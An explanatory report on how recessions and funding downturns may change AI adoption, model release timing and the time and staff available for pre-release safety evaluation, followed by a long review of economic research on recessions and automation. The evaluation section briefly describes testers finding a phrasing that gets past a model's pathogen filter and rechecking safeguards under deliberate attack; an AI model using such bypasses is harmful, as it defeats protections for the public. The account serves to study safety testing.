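# How economic downturns affect the pace of AI deployment and the time available for safety evaluation

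## What counts as a downturn, as deployment and as time for safety evaluation?

Economic downturns change how readily employers adopt AI and the conditions under which AI companies decide when to launch a new model. That decision also determines how long anyone can test the model for dangerous abilities before launch. Economists have spent decades studying employers in downturns, mostly with older kinds of automation. Nobody appears to have measured how a downturn affects the number of days testers get with a model, so each step between the two has to be examined separately.

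A downturn could speed up or slow down both employers' adoption of AI and developers' release of new models. An employer whose sales fall has a reason to replace workers with software, but also a reason to stop buying software. A developer short of money may delay a launch because customers aren't spending, or rush it because the company needs the revenue. The effect depends on the kind of downturn and on who is deciding, but everyday language often doesn't distinguish these. People use "recession" for a drop in share prices, and "deployment" both for a bank giving its clerks a chatbot and for a laboratory putting a new model on sale.

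### Recessions and funding downturns

A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts for months. For the United States, the usual authority is a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* sets out the committee's three criteria: depth, diffusion (how widely the fall spreads across the economy) and duration. An extreme reading on one can partly make up for a weak reading on another. The committee counted early 2020 as a recession, although it lasted only two months, because activity fell so far and so widely. The committee gives most weight to payroll employment outside farming and to real personal income without government transfers. It does not count a decline confined to one sector as a recession, so a collapse among AI companies alone would not qualify, however deep it was.

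The committee also waits until it is confident that a recession has occurred, so its announcements come months after the peak. Firms that cut budgets or rush out products before then are reacting to their orders and lenders.

A funding downturn is a period in which investors and lenders give an industry less money or charge more for it, with or without a recession. No committee dates these. A common gauge is venture capital, the money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for part ownership. Set beside the recession dates that NBER lists, the venture figures since 2000 show the two kinds of downturn arriving together twice and separately twice:

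- 2001, both: during a recession that ran from March to November, new commitments to US venture funds fell to $37.9 billion for the year, from $105.8 billion in 2000, according to the National Science Board's *Industry, Technology, and the Global Marketplace*.
- 2008–09, both: the recession ran from December 2007 to June 2009, and SSTI's *U.S. Venture Capital Dollars and Deals, 1995-2009* puts US venture investment at $28.3 billion in 2008 and $17.7 billion in 2009.
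- 2020, a recession without a lasting funding downturn: US startups raised a record $130 billion that year, on the count that Axios' *Venture capital's record-smashing year* (2021) preferred.
- 2022, a funding downturn without a recession: global venture funding fell 35% to $445 billion, as Mathews (2023), in *Here's how VC funding is shaping up now, in 3 charts*, reported from Crunchbase data.

The 2001 figures are for commitments to venture funds, those for the other years are for money invested in companies, and the 2022 figures cover the whole world instead of the United States, so only the directions of change can be compared. Recessions and funding downturns also differ in timing. The 2001 recession was over by December of that year, but commitments to venture funds fell again in 2002, to $7.7 billion. A technology company could have failed to find financing in 2002 even though the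 economy was growing.

Late 2026 has so far looked more like 2022 than 2008. AI shares fell steeply in November, but the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the latest reported quarter, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). The forecasters in The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* expect growth to continue, but economists at Bank of America warn that a bust in AI investment would raise the risk of a recession.

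### Adoption and release

"Deployment" here means both release, a developer's decision to make a model available to users outside the company, and adoption, an employer's decision to use automation or AI in its own work. Lawyers often use the word for release alone. In California's law on frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given date), for example, the party that "deploys" a model is its developer.

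Only the release of new models directly affects the time available for testing. An insurer that moves its claims desk onto an AI model during a recession may well choose one that has been on sale for a year, which takes no time away from safety tests. Adoption affects testing indirectly, because each week of delay loses the developer more sales when employers are eager to buy. A recession could therefore speed up adoption and lengthen testing, if employers turned to models already on the market while developers saw little to gain from releasing a new one. It could also do the reverse, so a slump that slows adoption would not necessarily give evaluators more time.

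A model can also do harm before release, since developers use new models internally before they sell them. California separately requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A long wait before release protects the public from misuse by the model's users, but it does less about what the model might do on the developer's own computers.

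### From a trained model to a released one

A developer finishes training a model with little certainty about what it can do. Safety evaluation means testing the model for dangerous capabilities, misuse and unintended behaviour, and checking that its safeguards work.

The European Union's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI describes the steps in unusual detail. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text of 10 July 2025. According to METR (2026), which itself tests frontier models, signatories are expected to comply from August 2025, with enforcement starting in August 2026. A company may decline to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

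Internal testing usually comes first. Much of the difficulty is in elicitation, or getting the model to show the most it can do. A model that fails a task because of a clumsy prompt or a software bug looks safer than it is. Signatories therefore commit to matching the effort a plausible attacker would make and, where appropriate, to giving testers the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not hide an ability.

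Signatories also undertake to bring in independent outside evaluators. Some are private organisations, such as METR. Others belong to governments, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023. The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. The second exception could matter in a downturn. If outside evaluators lose staff and turn work away, a developer can go ahead without them and still comply with the code, provided it accounts for the added uncertainty when judging the risk.

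When testing finds a problem, engineers fix it and somebody has to test again. For example, if a tester finds a phrasing that gets past the filter on questions about pathogens, engineers may retrain the model or build a better filter. Either change can open a new gap or make an earlier result out of date. The code requires signatories to check whether their safeguards hold up under deliberate attack, and notes that parts of the risk analysis may need repeating. In practice, developers keep testing and fixing until the results are good enough or the launch date arrives.

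After testing, a release still needs approval. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The executives who weigh the test results also answer for the company's finances, so if a shortage of money affects a release date, it is likely to do so at this stage.

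The last step is publication. Signatories of the EU code send the European AI Office a report on the model before it goes on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, California's law requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, and large developers must include the results of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. ZwillGen says developers can meet that duty with a system card, which describes a model and the tests they ran on it.

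### Why time and capacity both matter

Evaluation time runs from when testers get a near-final model to when it is released. Evaluation capacity is the staff, money, computing power and model access that determine how much testing fits into that time. The EU code has separate entries for time, computing budgets, staffing, engineering support and model access. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable time for most risks and methods.

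*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also treats time separately from access to the model and information about it. The paper reports that outside evaluators have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. With longer periods, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, find the bugs in those tests and run them again. Longer evaluations also take up developers' staff time, because employees have to oversee the outside work, and they can disrupt the release schedule.

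Extra testers can't always make up for a short testing period. Suppose a first round of tests takes four tester-weeks of labour, engineers need one week to fix the problems, and checking the fix takes two more tester-weeks. Four testers working for two weeks supply eight tester-weeks, as do two testers working for four weeks. The team of four finishes the first round in one week and the engineers spend the second week on the fix, so the model is released with the fix unchecked. The team of two finishes the first round in two weeks, the engineers make the fix in the third week, and the testers check it in the fourth.

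More generally, take $N$ testers, a first round of $W$ tester-weeks, a fix that takes $F$ weeks and a retest of $R$ tester-weeks. One full cycle fits into an evaluation time of $T$ weeks only if

$$\frac{W}{N} + F + \frac{R}{N} \le T.$$

Hiring shrinks the first and last terms and does nothing to $F$. With the numbers above, a developer that insists on two weeks needs six testers, or twelve tester-weeks of labour where eight would have done over a month. If it insists on one week, no number of testers is enough. (The formula assumes that the work divides evenly among testers, which overstates what hiring buys.)

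A longer evaluation period can also fail to produce more testing if the developer cuts staff. Suppose a downturn leads the developer to postpone the launch by a week and lay off two of its four testers. Evaluation time rises from two weeks to three, which looks like an improvement. But a full testing cycle now takes four weeks instead of two and a half, so the team misses the launch date by a week instead of half a week. Evaluation time as defined here includes time when no one is working on the model, so a longer gap before release is weak evidence of more testing unless one also knows who was testing and with what computing power.

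### The four groups a downturn reaches

Adopters are employers that buy or build AI for their own use. A recession reduces their sales, which makes labour savings attractive and new projects hard to pay for. Developers build the models. A recession affects them mainly through their customers, while a funding downturn affects them through their investors and lenders. Either kind of downturn can give a developer reason to wait or to hurry, depending on how much cash it has left and what its rivals are doing.

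The evaluators who test AI models work for developers, independent organisations or governments, so a downturn can cut one team's budget without affecting another's. Governments also write the rules on testing and pay for some of it. In a weak economy, they may want lighter rules to encourage growth, but may also face pressure for tighter ones from voters who fear for their jobs.

These effects can go in opposite directions in the same year, so a single verdict on "AI in a downturn" hides most of what matters. The type of downturn gives a rough idea of who will be affected first. A recession with plentiful funding, as in 2020, mainly affects adopters. When funding becomes scarce in a growing economy, as in 2022, adopters may notice little, but developers that depend on outside funding have to decide what to cut and how soon they need a new product to sell.

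## Why might a recession speed automation up or slow it down?

An employer that automates part of its work pays first and benefits later. It buys the system, loses output while staff reorganise around it, and only then saves on wages. A recession changes each of these amounts, and not all in the same direction. Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?*, set out the arguments for acceleration and for delay and conclude that theory can't settle which is stronger. (Routine-biased technological change means technology replacing work that follows set procedures, such as clerical and assembly work.)

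### Lost output costs less in a slump

The main argument that recessions speed up automation is that they lower the opportunity cost of installing new equipment. A factory that stops a production line for a month to install robots gives up a month of sales, which is a smaller loss when the line would have stood half idle anyway. In Aghion and Saint-Paul's *On the Virtue of Bad Times*, an early model of this effect, firms put more capital and labour into technological and managerial improvements during recessions.

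This example uses invented numbers and does not discount future money. A firm is considering software that would take over part of its clerical work. The software costs $1.0m, and the firm would lose four weeks of output while switching to it. A week's output is worth $0.5m in a boom and $0.2m in a slump. The software also saves less in a slump, because there is less work for it to take over.

| | Boom | Slump |
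|---|---|---|
| Fee | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Four weeks of lost output | $2.0m | $0.8m |
| Savings over two years | $2.4m | $2.0m |
| Net result | −$0.6m | +$0.2m |

The firm should turn down the software in the boom and buy it in the slump, even though the savings are smaller then, because the slump reduces the cost of disruption by $1.2m and the savings by only $0.4m.

This depends on how disruptive the switch is. If it takes $k$ weeks, the net results in millions of dollars are

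$$\text{boom: } 1.4 - 0.5k \qquad\qquad \text{slump: } 1.0 - 0.2k.$$

The switch is profitable in a boom if it takes less than 2.8 weeks, and in a slump if it takes less than five. The slump therefore changes the decision only for projects that take between 2.8 and five weeks. If the switch takes less than about 1.3 weeks, it is more profitable in a boom than in a slump. This mechanism therefore doesn't speed up the adoption of a tool that staff can start using in an afternoon, however deep the recession.

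*Virtues of Bad Times* (Aghion and Saint-Paul, 1998) considers two alternative hypotheses: improving productivity either reduces current production or has a cost unrelated to it. The argument that recessions speed up automation requires the cost to be lost production. If the cost is mostly a fee, a slump reduces the benefit of automating but not the cost.

The fall in output also has to be large. Even if savings stayed at $2.4m, the value of a week's output would have to drop by 30%, to $0.35m, before the four-week switch broke even. National output falls by much less than that in an ordinary recession, so the mechanism works mainly through the firms hit hardest and may not show up in economy-wide averages.

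The length of the slump matters too. Suppose savings shrink in proportion to the value of output for as long as the slump lasts. The $2.0m in the table then corresponds to a slump of just under seven months followed by a full recovery. A ten-month slump reduces the savings to $1.8m, and the project only breaks even. If the slump lasts the whole two years, the savings are $0.96m and the firm loses $0.84m. Automating is most profitable when the slump is under way while the firm reorganises and ends soon afterwards. *On the effects of economic fluctuations on productivity growth* (Menezes, 2004) similarly concludes that temporary falls in demand may raise productivity, but only if real interest rates do not rise too much at the same time. In that model, supply shocks have no effect on productivity growth.

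### Layoffs are easier to make

The savings in the example are mostly wages, so the firm gets them only by employing fewer people. Rabensteiner and Guschanski collect several reasons why this is easier in a recession. Layoffs may cost the firm less. Employees and the public also tend to think job cuts are fairer when an employer is responding to an outside shock than when it acts on its own initiative. And managers who fear closure pay more attention to efficiency and less to growth.

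*Countercyclical Restructuring and Jobless Recoveries* (Berger, 2012) models firms that grow "fat" in booms and lay off their unproductive workers in recessions. The model is meant to explain two changes that Berger observes over the three recessions before the paper: employment began to recover later than output, and output per worker stopped falling in step with the economy. Berger suggests that weaker unions made it cheaper to fire people and easier to choose whom to fire. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *More on countercyclical restructuring and ZMP* (2011) quotes, Berger reports that in US states and industries where union coverage fell more, the tendency of productivity to follow the business cycle also weakened more.

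Berger calls this evidence suggestive, and it concerns layoffs more than automation. A firm that dismisses its ten least productive clerks raises its output per worker without automating anything. The firm automates only if it gives the clerks' work to a machine, or uses one to avoid hiring again when orders return.

It is also uncertain how much of the adjustment happens through layoffs. Hall argues in *Employment Efficiency and Sticky Wages* (2005) that unemployment rises in modern US recessions because jobs are hard to find, and that these recessions do not begin with a burst of layoffs. If Hall is right, cheap dismissal explains less than Berger's account implies. Recessions could still speed up automation, though, because a firm can automate a job after its holder leaves instead of advertising the vacancy. Rabensteiner and Guschanski expect the layoff mechanism to be weaker in countries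 where the law keeps dismissal expensive even in a recession.

### Firms with old methods close

The share of work that is automated can also rise without any employer automating more, if employers that use older methods go out of business. Economists call this the cleansing effect, after Caballero and Hammour's 1994 paper *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions*.

In their model, every plant uses the best technology available when its owner built it and keeps that technology for life. Each plant costs the same to run, which the model sets at 1. A plant of age $a$ at time $t$ produces $A(t-a)$ units and sells them at price $P(t)$, so its profit is

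$$P(t)\,A(t-a) - 1.$$

Newer plants produce more than older ones. The owner scraps a plant when its profit falls to zero, and the oldest plants reach that point first. Suppose an old plant produces 1.05 units and a new one produces 1.30. At a price of 1, both cover their costs. If a recession lowers the price by 10%, the old plant's revenue falls to 0.945, which no longer covers its costs, so it closes. The new plant still brings in 1.17 and stays open.

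But the price might not fall, because an industry can also respond to weak demand by building fewer new plants. If it cuts construction far enough, supply shrinks and the old plants survive. Caballero and Hammour call this insulation, and its extent depends on what it costs to build quickly. If a new plant costs the same however many others are being built, insulation is complete. The recession then reduces the number of new plants without closing any additional old ones, so it would only delay automation. If building many plants at once is expensive, firms prefer to spread construction evenly over time, so they keep building through the slump and more old plants close. In the US manufacturing data that Caballero and Hammour examine, job destruction varies much more over the business cycle than job creation does, so they conclude that insulation is very imperfect.

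Bresnahan and Raff's work on the American car industry in the Great Depression provides a historical example. By 1929, mass production had spread through only part of the industry, and many plants still relied on skilled craftsmen. Plant closures accounted for a third of the fall in the industry's employment. Most of the closures were permanent, and they mostly affected the smaller, less productive craft plants. Between 1929 and 1931, 13 plants opened and 60 closed, and over the next two years 9 opened and 45 closed. Mass production increased its share of the industry largely because craft plants closed.

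Whether cleansing counts as "faster automation" depends on the measure. It raises the share of work that firms do with new methods, but the model gives no reason for them to install more new equipment during the recession. In *Not-so-Cleansing Recessions* (Bajo, Bennhoff and Ferrari, 2025), more productive replacements arrive in the recovery.

Later work is less favourable to the idea. Caballero and Hammour themselves concluded in *The Cost of Recessions Revisited* (1999) that recessions reduce the cumulative amount of restructuring, although liquidations cluster in them. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger found that the movement of jobs between US businesses fell instead of rising in the Great Recession of 2007–09, because job creation dropped sharply. The movement that did occur raised productivity less than in earlier recessions.

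Recessions may also close the wrong firms. *The Scarring Effect of Recessions* presents a model in which they destroy young firms that might have made better use of innovations if they had survived to grow. A firm with modern methods may also close because its bank withdrew a credit line. LSE Business Review's *The 'cleansing effect' of recessions* (2017) puts the yearly failure rate of US establishments at 11.8% before the Great Recession and 13.5% during it, and discusses whether recessions still clear out less productive firms when firms face financial constraints.

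### A transition that recessions bring forward

*Short-run pain, long-run gain?* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2018) extends the opportunity-cost argument from one firm to a whole economy. In its model, the economy is partway through a long transition to a technology that needs more skilled workers. Firms have to adopt the technology and workers have to learn the skills, both of which take resources away from current production. That production is worth less in a downturn, so firms do more of their adopting, and workers more of their training, during one.

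Retraining makes the recession deeper because workers leave their jobs to do it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people are at work and a shock cuts what each produces by 5%. Output falls by 5%, or by about 7% if 20 of them also leave to retrain. But when demand recovers, the economy has more skilled workers and more firms ready to employ them, so automation is further along than it would have been without the recession.

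A firm's decision to adopt a technology and a worker's decision to learn to use it also support each other, because neither gains much unless the other invests too. A recession that lowers the cost of both could therefore bring the transition forward by more than one that affects only firms. By the same reasoning, a recession in which workers couldn't afford to retrain would bring it forward by less.

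The model explains why adoption might cluster in recessions, but it is weaker evidence that this happens. Kopytov and colleagues start from earlier findings that technology favouring skilled workers spread faster during the Great Recession, so those findings can't independently test the model. The model also takes the transition as given, and recessions change only its timing. In an economy with no promising new technology, a recession would have no adoption to bring forward. Standard neoclassical growth models also assume that a firm can finance any profitable project, which is often the most doubtful assumption in a recession.

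### Weak demand and the value of waiting

A recession might slow automation by weakening demand. The Kaldor-Verdoorn law holds that growing demand leads to growing productivity. When orders rise, firms buy equipment to meet them, and new equipment comes with newer technology. Larger volumes also let firms specialise and learn by doing. Rabensteiner and Guschanski infer that stagnant demand slows the adoption of new technology.

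A lot of automation happens when firms expand. The software example doesn't cover this, because the firm there was replacing existing work while staying the same size. A retailer may fill a second warehouse with robots because there is no existing workforce to reorganise, but in a recession it doesn't build the warehouse.

Uncertainty gives firms another reason to hold off. Dixit and Pindyck formalised this in 1994 as a theory of "real options", which Rabensteiner and Guschanski apply to recessions. If a firm can't get its money back after investing, and will know more later, being able to wait is valuable, so even a project that is profitable on average can be worth postponing.

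Suppose the firm in the slump doesn't know whether it will keep its largest customer. If it does, the software saves $3.0m over the two years, and if it doesn't, $1.0m. These outcomes are equally likely, so average savings are still $2.0m, and switching now, at a cost of $1.8m, still gains $0.2m on average. But the firm will know about the customer in three months. If it waits, it gives up an eighth of the savings, which leaves $2.625m in the good case, or a gain of $0.825m after the cost of switching. In the bad case it doesn't buy the software and loses nothing. Waiting therefore gains about $0.41m on average, about twice as much as switching now.

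That calculation assumes the slump is still going on three months later. If a week's output is worth $0.5m again by then, switching costs $3.0m in total, and the firm won't do it even in the good case. Uncertainty and opportunity cost therefore conflict most when a firm expects a quick recovery, because waiting for information means missing the period when reorganising is cheap. They conflict less in a long slump, because the firm can wait and still reorganise cheaply, and the savings are smaller anyway.

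A firm also has more reason to wait when it can recover less of the cost. A monthly subscription that it can cancel is easier to try under uncertainty than a custom system with a large upfront fee.

Rabensteiner and Guschanski cite Bloom's 2009 work for evidence that firms delay decisions when uncertainty rises in recessions, which reduces hiring, investment and output. They also cite earlier research by Bloom and colleagues in which the pause in hiring and investment stops resources from moving between firms. Uncertainty would then weaken the cleansing effect as well as delay adoption inside each firm.

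### Firms that cannot pay for the switch

A firm faces a credit constraint when it cannot borrow or raise money for a project that would be profitable. A milder problem is more expensive credit. In the software example, an extra $0.3m in financing costs turns the $0.2m gain from switching in a slump into a $0.1m loss. That is still better than the $0.6m loss from switching in a boom, but the firm should now not switch at either time. This is what Menezes's condition about interest rates means in practice.

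A firm may also be unable to borrow at any interest rate. In the slump, the project costs it $1.8m in fees and lost output within about a month but saves an average of $83,000 a month, so it takes nearly 22 months to recover the money. Without a loan, a company with three months of cash left can't take on the project, even if it would come out ahead over two years.

Falling sales make reorganisation cheap, but they also drain the cash that would pay for it. The firms with the most to gain from the opportunity-cost mechanism may therefore be the ones least able to use it. Rabensteiner and Guschanski expect the constraint to matter most for firms that rely on outside finance. (Financing also limits research spending, which matters more to companies that build AI than to those that buy it.)

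Weak demand and uncertainty can limit investment more than tight credit does. Rabensteiner and Guschanski cite a study by Disney and colleagues, who found that these were the main reasons UK firms held back investment after the Great Recession. More customers or a clearer outlook would have done more to raise those firms' investment than cheaper loans.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Investment is the most direct evidence, but a fall in total investment reveals little about automation, because firms put off new offices and delivery vans in a recession regardless. Comparing spending on equipment and software between hard-hit and lightly hit industries is more informative. The hard-hit industries should spend relatively more on automation if the opportunity-cost effect outweighs weak demand, uncertainty and tight credit, and relatively less if it doesn't. Cleansing is harder to detect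 this way, since closures can raise the automated share of an industry while its investment falls.

Routine jobs are easier to count, but changes in their number are harder to interpret. If a recession speeds automation up, these jobs should disappear faster in hard-hit industries and not come back, whereas if it slows automation down, their long decline should slow. But recessions often hit manufacturing, which employs many routine workers, so a sudden loss of routine jobs could reflect lost orders. If firms hire for the same jobs again once orders return, they probably did not automate the work. Permanent job losses together with rising investment in equipment would be much better evidence that a recession sped automation up, and studies of past recessions have looked for both.

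Comparing cash-rich firms with credit-constrained firms whose sales fell by the same amount could show why a recession speeds automation up or slows it down. If only the cash-rich firms automate, the opportunity-cost argument is sound, but a lack of credit keeps it from applying more widely. If the cash-rich firms also hold off, credit can't be the main reason, and weak demand or uncertainty is the more likely explanation. If the constrained firms cut as many routine jobs as the cash-rich ones but buy no new equipment, they are shrinking without automating.

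The pace of adoption after a recession offers another test. If firms postponed projects because of uncertainty, adoption should jump once the outlook clears. If Kopytov and colleagues are right, firms will already have carried out some of those projects during the recession, leaving fewer for the years that follow.

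## What happened to automation in past recessions?

Routine jobs in the United States, such as bank teller, travel agent, clerk and production-line assembler, have disappeared mostly during recessions. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, tracked employment in these jobs from 1980 to 2017 and found that the declines clustered around recessions, nationally and within individual states. Zhang (2019), in *Labor‐Technology Substitution*, cites figures from an earlier version of their paper showing that routine jobs made up 89% of all job loss in the 1990 recession, 91% in 2001 and 94% in 2008–09.

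Many of the jobs lost in recent recessions did not come back. In the two years after a recession's low point, US employment used to grow by a little over 5%, but after recessions between 1990 and the early 2010s it grew by just under 1%, according to research that Graetz and Michaels (2016) cite in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* Jaimovich and Siu attribute these "jobless recoveries" to the permanent loss of routine jobs, because the people who held them need time to move into other occupations. Recessions before the 1980s did not speed up the loss of routine jobs in this way.

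### Losing a job and buying a machine

Employment figures show when employers cut jobs, which may not be when they automated the work. Suppose a bank installed accounting software in 1999, kept its surplus clerks while business was good, and laid them off in 2001. The figures would show routine jobs disappearing during a recession, although the bank had automated the work during a boom and the recession affected only the timing of the layoffs.

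Routine jobs can also disappear without any new machine, as when a manufacturer moves its assembly work abroad. The usual definition of routine-biased technological change is broad enough to include offshoring. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, for example, defines it as machines and overseas labour replacing routine jobs. Lost orders can't fully explain Jaimovich and Siu's findings, because many of the jobs never came back. But their evidence can't separate offshoring from automation, or software that a firm bought in the recession from software it already had.

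Research on individual US cities and firms gets closer to an answer, because it covers investment as well as jobs.

### Job advertisements in hard-hit cities

Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 381 US metropolitan areas. The advertisements date from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, so they show what employers wanted before and after the Great Recession. National events were the same for every area, but some areas lost far more jobs than others. If the recession itself changed what employers wanted, the change should be larger in the areas that lost more jobs.

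Compared with employers in cities lightly hit by the recession, those in hard-hit cities became about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for education and experience in job ads, and 2 to 3 points more likely to ask for cognitive and computer skills. The increase was greatest in routine office occupations, where software is most likely to take over part of the work. A firm that buys a program to process its invoices may still advertise for an invoice clerk, but for one who can run the program and correct its mistakes.

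A surplus of applicants may also have made employers choosier, but it probably isn't the full explanation. An employer with fifty applicants for a clerk's job can require a degree and still fill it. If that were the only reason, employers should have dropped the requirement as applicants became scarce, but Hershbein and Kahn found that the difference between cities lasted until at least the end of 2015. The Upjohn Institute attributes this persistence mainly to the firms that had raised their requirements early in the recovery. Wages in routine office occupations also rose relative to others, which is hard to explain if employers were only taking advantage of the surplus.

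The evidence on investment is more direct. Skill requirements rose most in the cities and firms where capital investment also rose most. This is a correlation, and "capital" includes much more than software, but an employer that was only being choosier about applicants would have had no reason to buy more equipment.

How the recession produced the change is less clear. According to Dutta's summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Hershbein and Kahn favour the cleansing effect but don't commit to one explanation. Yet most of the rise in skill requirements happened within the same occupation at the same firm. Closures can't explain that part, so it fits the opportunity-cost argument better.

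The data include no advertisements from 2008 or 2009, so it is also unclear whether firms reorganised in the depths of the recession or in the first year of the recovery.

### Firms with many routine workers

Zhang looked for both halves of the process, fewer routine workers and more machines, inside the same US firms. The data cover 1.2 million workplaces between 1990 and 2014, a period with three recessions, and record employment and wages in more than 800 occupations. From these Zhang calculated the share of each firm's wage bill that went to routine workers:

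$$\text{routine share} = \frac{\text{wages paid to routine workers}}{\text{total wages}}.$$

Zhang then compared high-share and low-share firms within the same industry. When economic growth was weak, the high-share firms invested more in machines, especially computers, than the low-share firms did. They also cut more routine jobs, and the firms that invested the most made the largest cuts. Zhang believes this is the first evidence that individual firms replace routine workers with machines during downturns. It is also the best evidence for the opportunity-cost argument.

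Zhang compares firms with each other, so the finding doesn't show that firms buy more machines in a recession than in a boom. Suppose that in a recession a firm with many clerks cuts its spending on machines from $10m to $8m, while a competitor with few clerks cuts its spending from $10m to $5m. This fits Zhang's finding, because the first firm invests more than the second, but both buy fewer machines than before.

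Stock prices offer some indirect support. If a firm can save money in bad times by automating, a recession should hurt it less, and investors should regard its stock as safer. Zhang found that the stocks of firms with the highest routine shares were at least 20% less sensitive to the market than those of firms with the lowest. They also returned 3.9% a year less, as one would expect of a safer investment. In recessions, high-share firms cut their operating costs more and lost less of their market value than low-share firms, but there was no such difference in expansions. That contrast would be harder to explain if high-share firms were simply safer all the time.

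Firms with high routine shares also had higher cash flows. Zhang attributes this to profitable firms putting off automation because an interruption would cost them more. The higher cash flows also meant that many of the firms with clerks left to replace could pay to replace them when a recession came. The share-price tests cover only listed companies, which usually find it easier to raise money than small firms do. A small firm that is short of cash might respond to the same recession quite differently.

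*Occupational Restructuring after the Great Recession* compares individual US workplaces in areas that the recession hit hard with workplaces elsewhere. Those in hard-hit areas employed fewer people until at least 2015. They cut clerical and routine manual jobs and were more likely to add professional and computer-related ones. Lost orders alone would not lead a workplace to hire programmers, so this looks like reorganisation, though staffing figures can't show what equipment the workplaces bought.

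### Hard-hit industries in Western Europe

The best evidence from outside the United States suggests the opposite. Rabensteiner and Guschanski studied 15 West European countries between 2003 and 2018, using survey records on more than 1.5 million workers. They scored each occupation by how repetitive and structured its work is, and ranked machine operators as the most routine and chief executives as the least. They measured the recession by the change in each industry's value added (its output minus the inputs it buys) from 2007 to 2009. Value added fell by about 31% in Irish construction, for instance, and grew by about 8% in French finance.

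They then compared routine jobs with other jobs in the same industry and country. Over the whole period, hours worked in jobs one standard deviation more routine than average grew 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly than hours in average jobs. If recessions speed up automation, this gap should have widened most in the hard-hit industries.

Instead, it closed there. Adding up the coefficients in Rabensteiner and Guschanski's preferred estimate gives the annual growth of the more routine job after 2009, relative to an average job in the same industry and country, in percentage points:

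$$g = -1.6 + 2.0\,s.$$

Here $s$ is the severity of the recession, with 0 for a lightly hit industry (the tenth percentile) and 1 for a hard-hit one (the ninetieth). Value added differs by about 16% between the two. Relative to average jobs, routine jobs lost 1.6 points a year in the lightly hit industry and gained 0.4 points a year in the hard-hit one.

The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Estimates that use the European figures directly range from 0.7 to 1.5 points a year. The higher estimates, from 1.8 to 2.8 points, come from predicting each European industry's slump from what happened to the same industry in the United States. This method is meant to remove the influence of local events, such as a wave of retirements, that could affect both an industry's output and its routine jobs. Routine jobs had followed similar trends in both groups of industries before the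 recession, which makes it more likely that the recession caused the later difference.

Routine workers in hard-hit industries may still have lost their jobs. Total employment in those industries fell during and after the recession and did not catch up with other industries until about 2014. The estimate means only that routine jobs in hard-hit industries fared better than other jobs in them. For example, an industry that lost a tenth of its routine jobs and a fifth of its other jobs would fit the pattern.

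Comparing industries with each other also shows only where routine jobs held up better, not whether the recession slowed their decline across Europe as a whole. In lightly hit industries, the gap between routine and average jobs widened from 0.2 points a year before the recession to 1.6 points after it. If the recession caused that change too, perhaps because firms with steady sales used the time to reorganise, it could have sped up automation in those industries while slowing it in harder-hit ones.

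Investment fell in the hard-hit industries too. By 2010, growth in their stock of buildings, machinery and other capital since 2007 was about 3% lower than in lightly hit ones, and the difference remained statistically significant until 2013. For information technology (IT), the shortfall reached about 10% in 2012, but that estimate is significant only by a lenient test, and the estimates for other years aren't significant even by that test. IT investment in the two groups later converged again. The evidence that hard-hit European industries held back on capital in general is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for IT is only suggestive.

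Rabensteiner and Guschanski found that workers in hard-hit European industries described their tasks as less standardised than before, relative to workers elsewhere. They take this as a sign of slower automation, because earlier research had found that technology tends to make the remaining jobs more routine. But it could also be a sign of faster automation, because work becomes less standardised when machines take over the standard tasks. Hershbein and Kahn interpret the shift towards more skilled work in American job advertisements that way. One of Rabensteiner and Guschanski's two estimates shows computer use falling in the hard-hit industries, which supports their interpretation, but the other shows no clear change.

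### Why the United States might be different

Rabensteiner and Guschanski suspect labour law, since US employers can dismiss staff more easily than those in any of their 15 countries except Denmark. They tested the idea within Europe, using an index of how freely employers can hire, fire and set wages. In 2007 it ran from 41.5 in Portugal and 44.2 in Germany to 99.9 in Denmark. For a recession of the same severity, routine jobs declined faster in the less regulated countries. (A sentence in the paper's introduction has this the wrong way round, but the results and the abstract agree.)

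This makes labour law a plausible but unproven explanation. The result comes from a single recession and 15 countries, and the weaker of the two estimates passes only the lenient test of significance. Countries with light regulation also differ from the rest in their banks, housing markets and other ways. Extending the result to the United States assumes that a relationship found within Europe also holds there.

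European firms may also care less about costs when deciding whether to invest. Rabensteiner and Guschanski cite studies by Tori and Onaran, which found that demand affects European firms' investment in fixed capital more than cost does. If so, a recession would put off more projects by reducing sales than it would encourage by making disruption less costly.

Different methods could instead explain the contrast, since the American researchers compared years, cities or firms and the Europeans compared industries. Graetz and Michaels provide a check because they applied the same method to the United States and other rich countries. Their data cover 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011, across 28 industries. If technology caused jobless recoveries, jobs in industries with a lot of routine work should have recovered more slowly after 1985, once computers had spread, than before.

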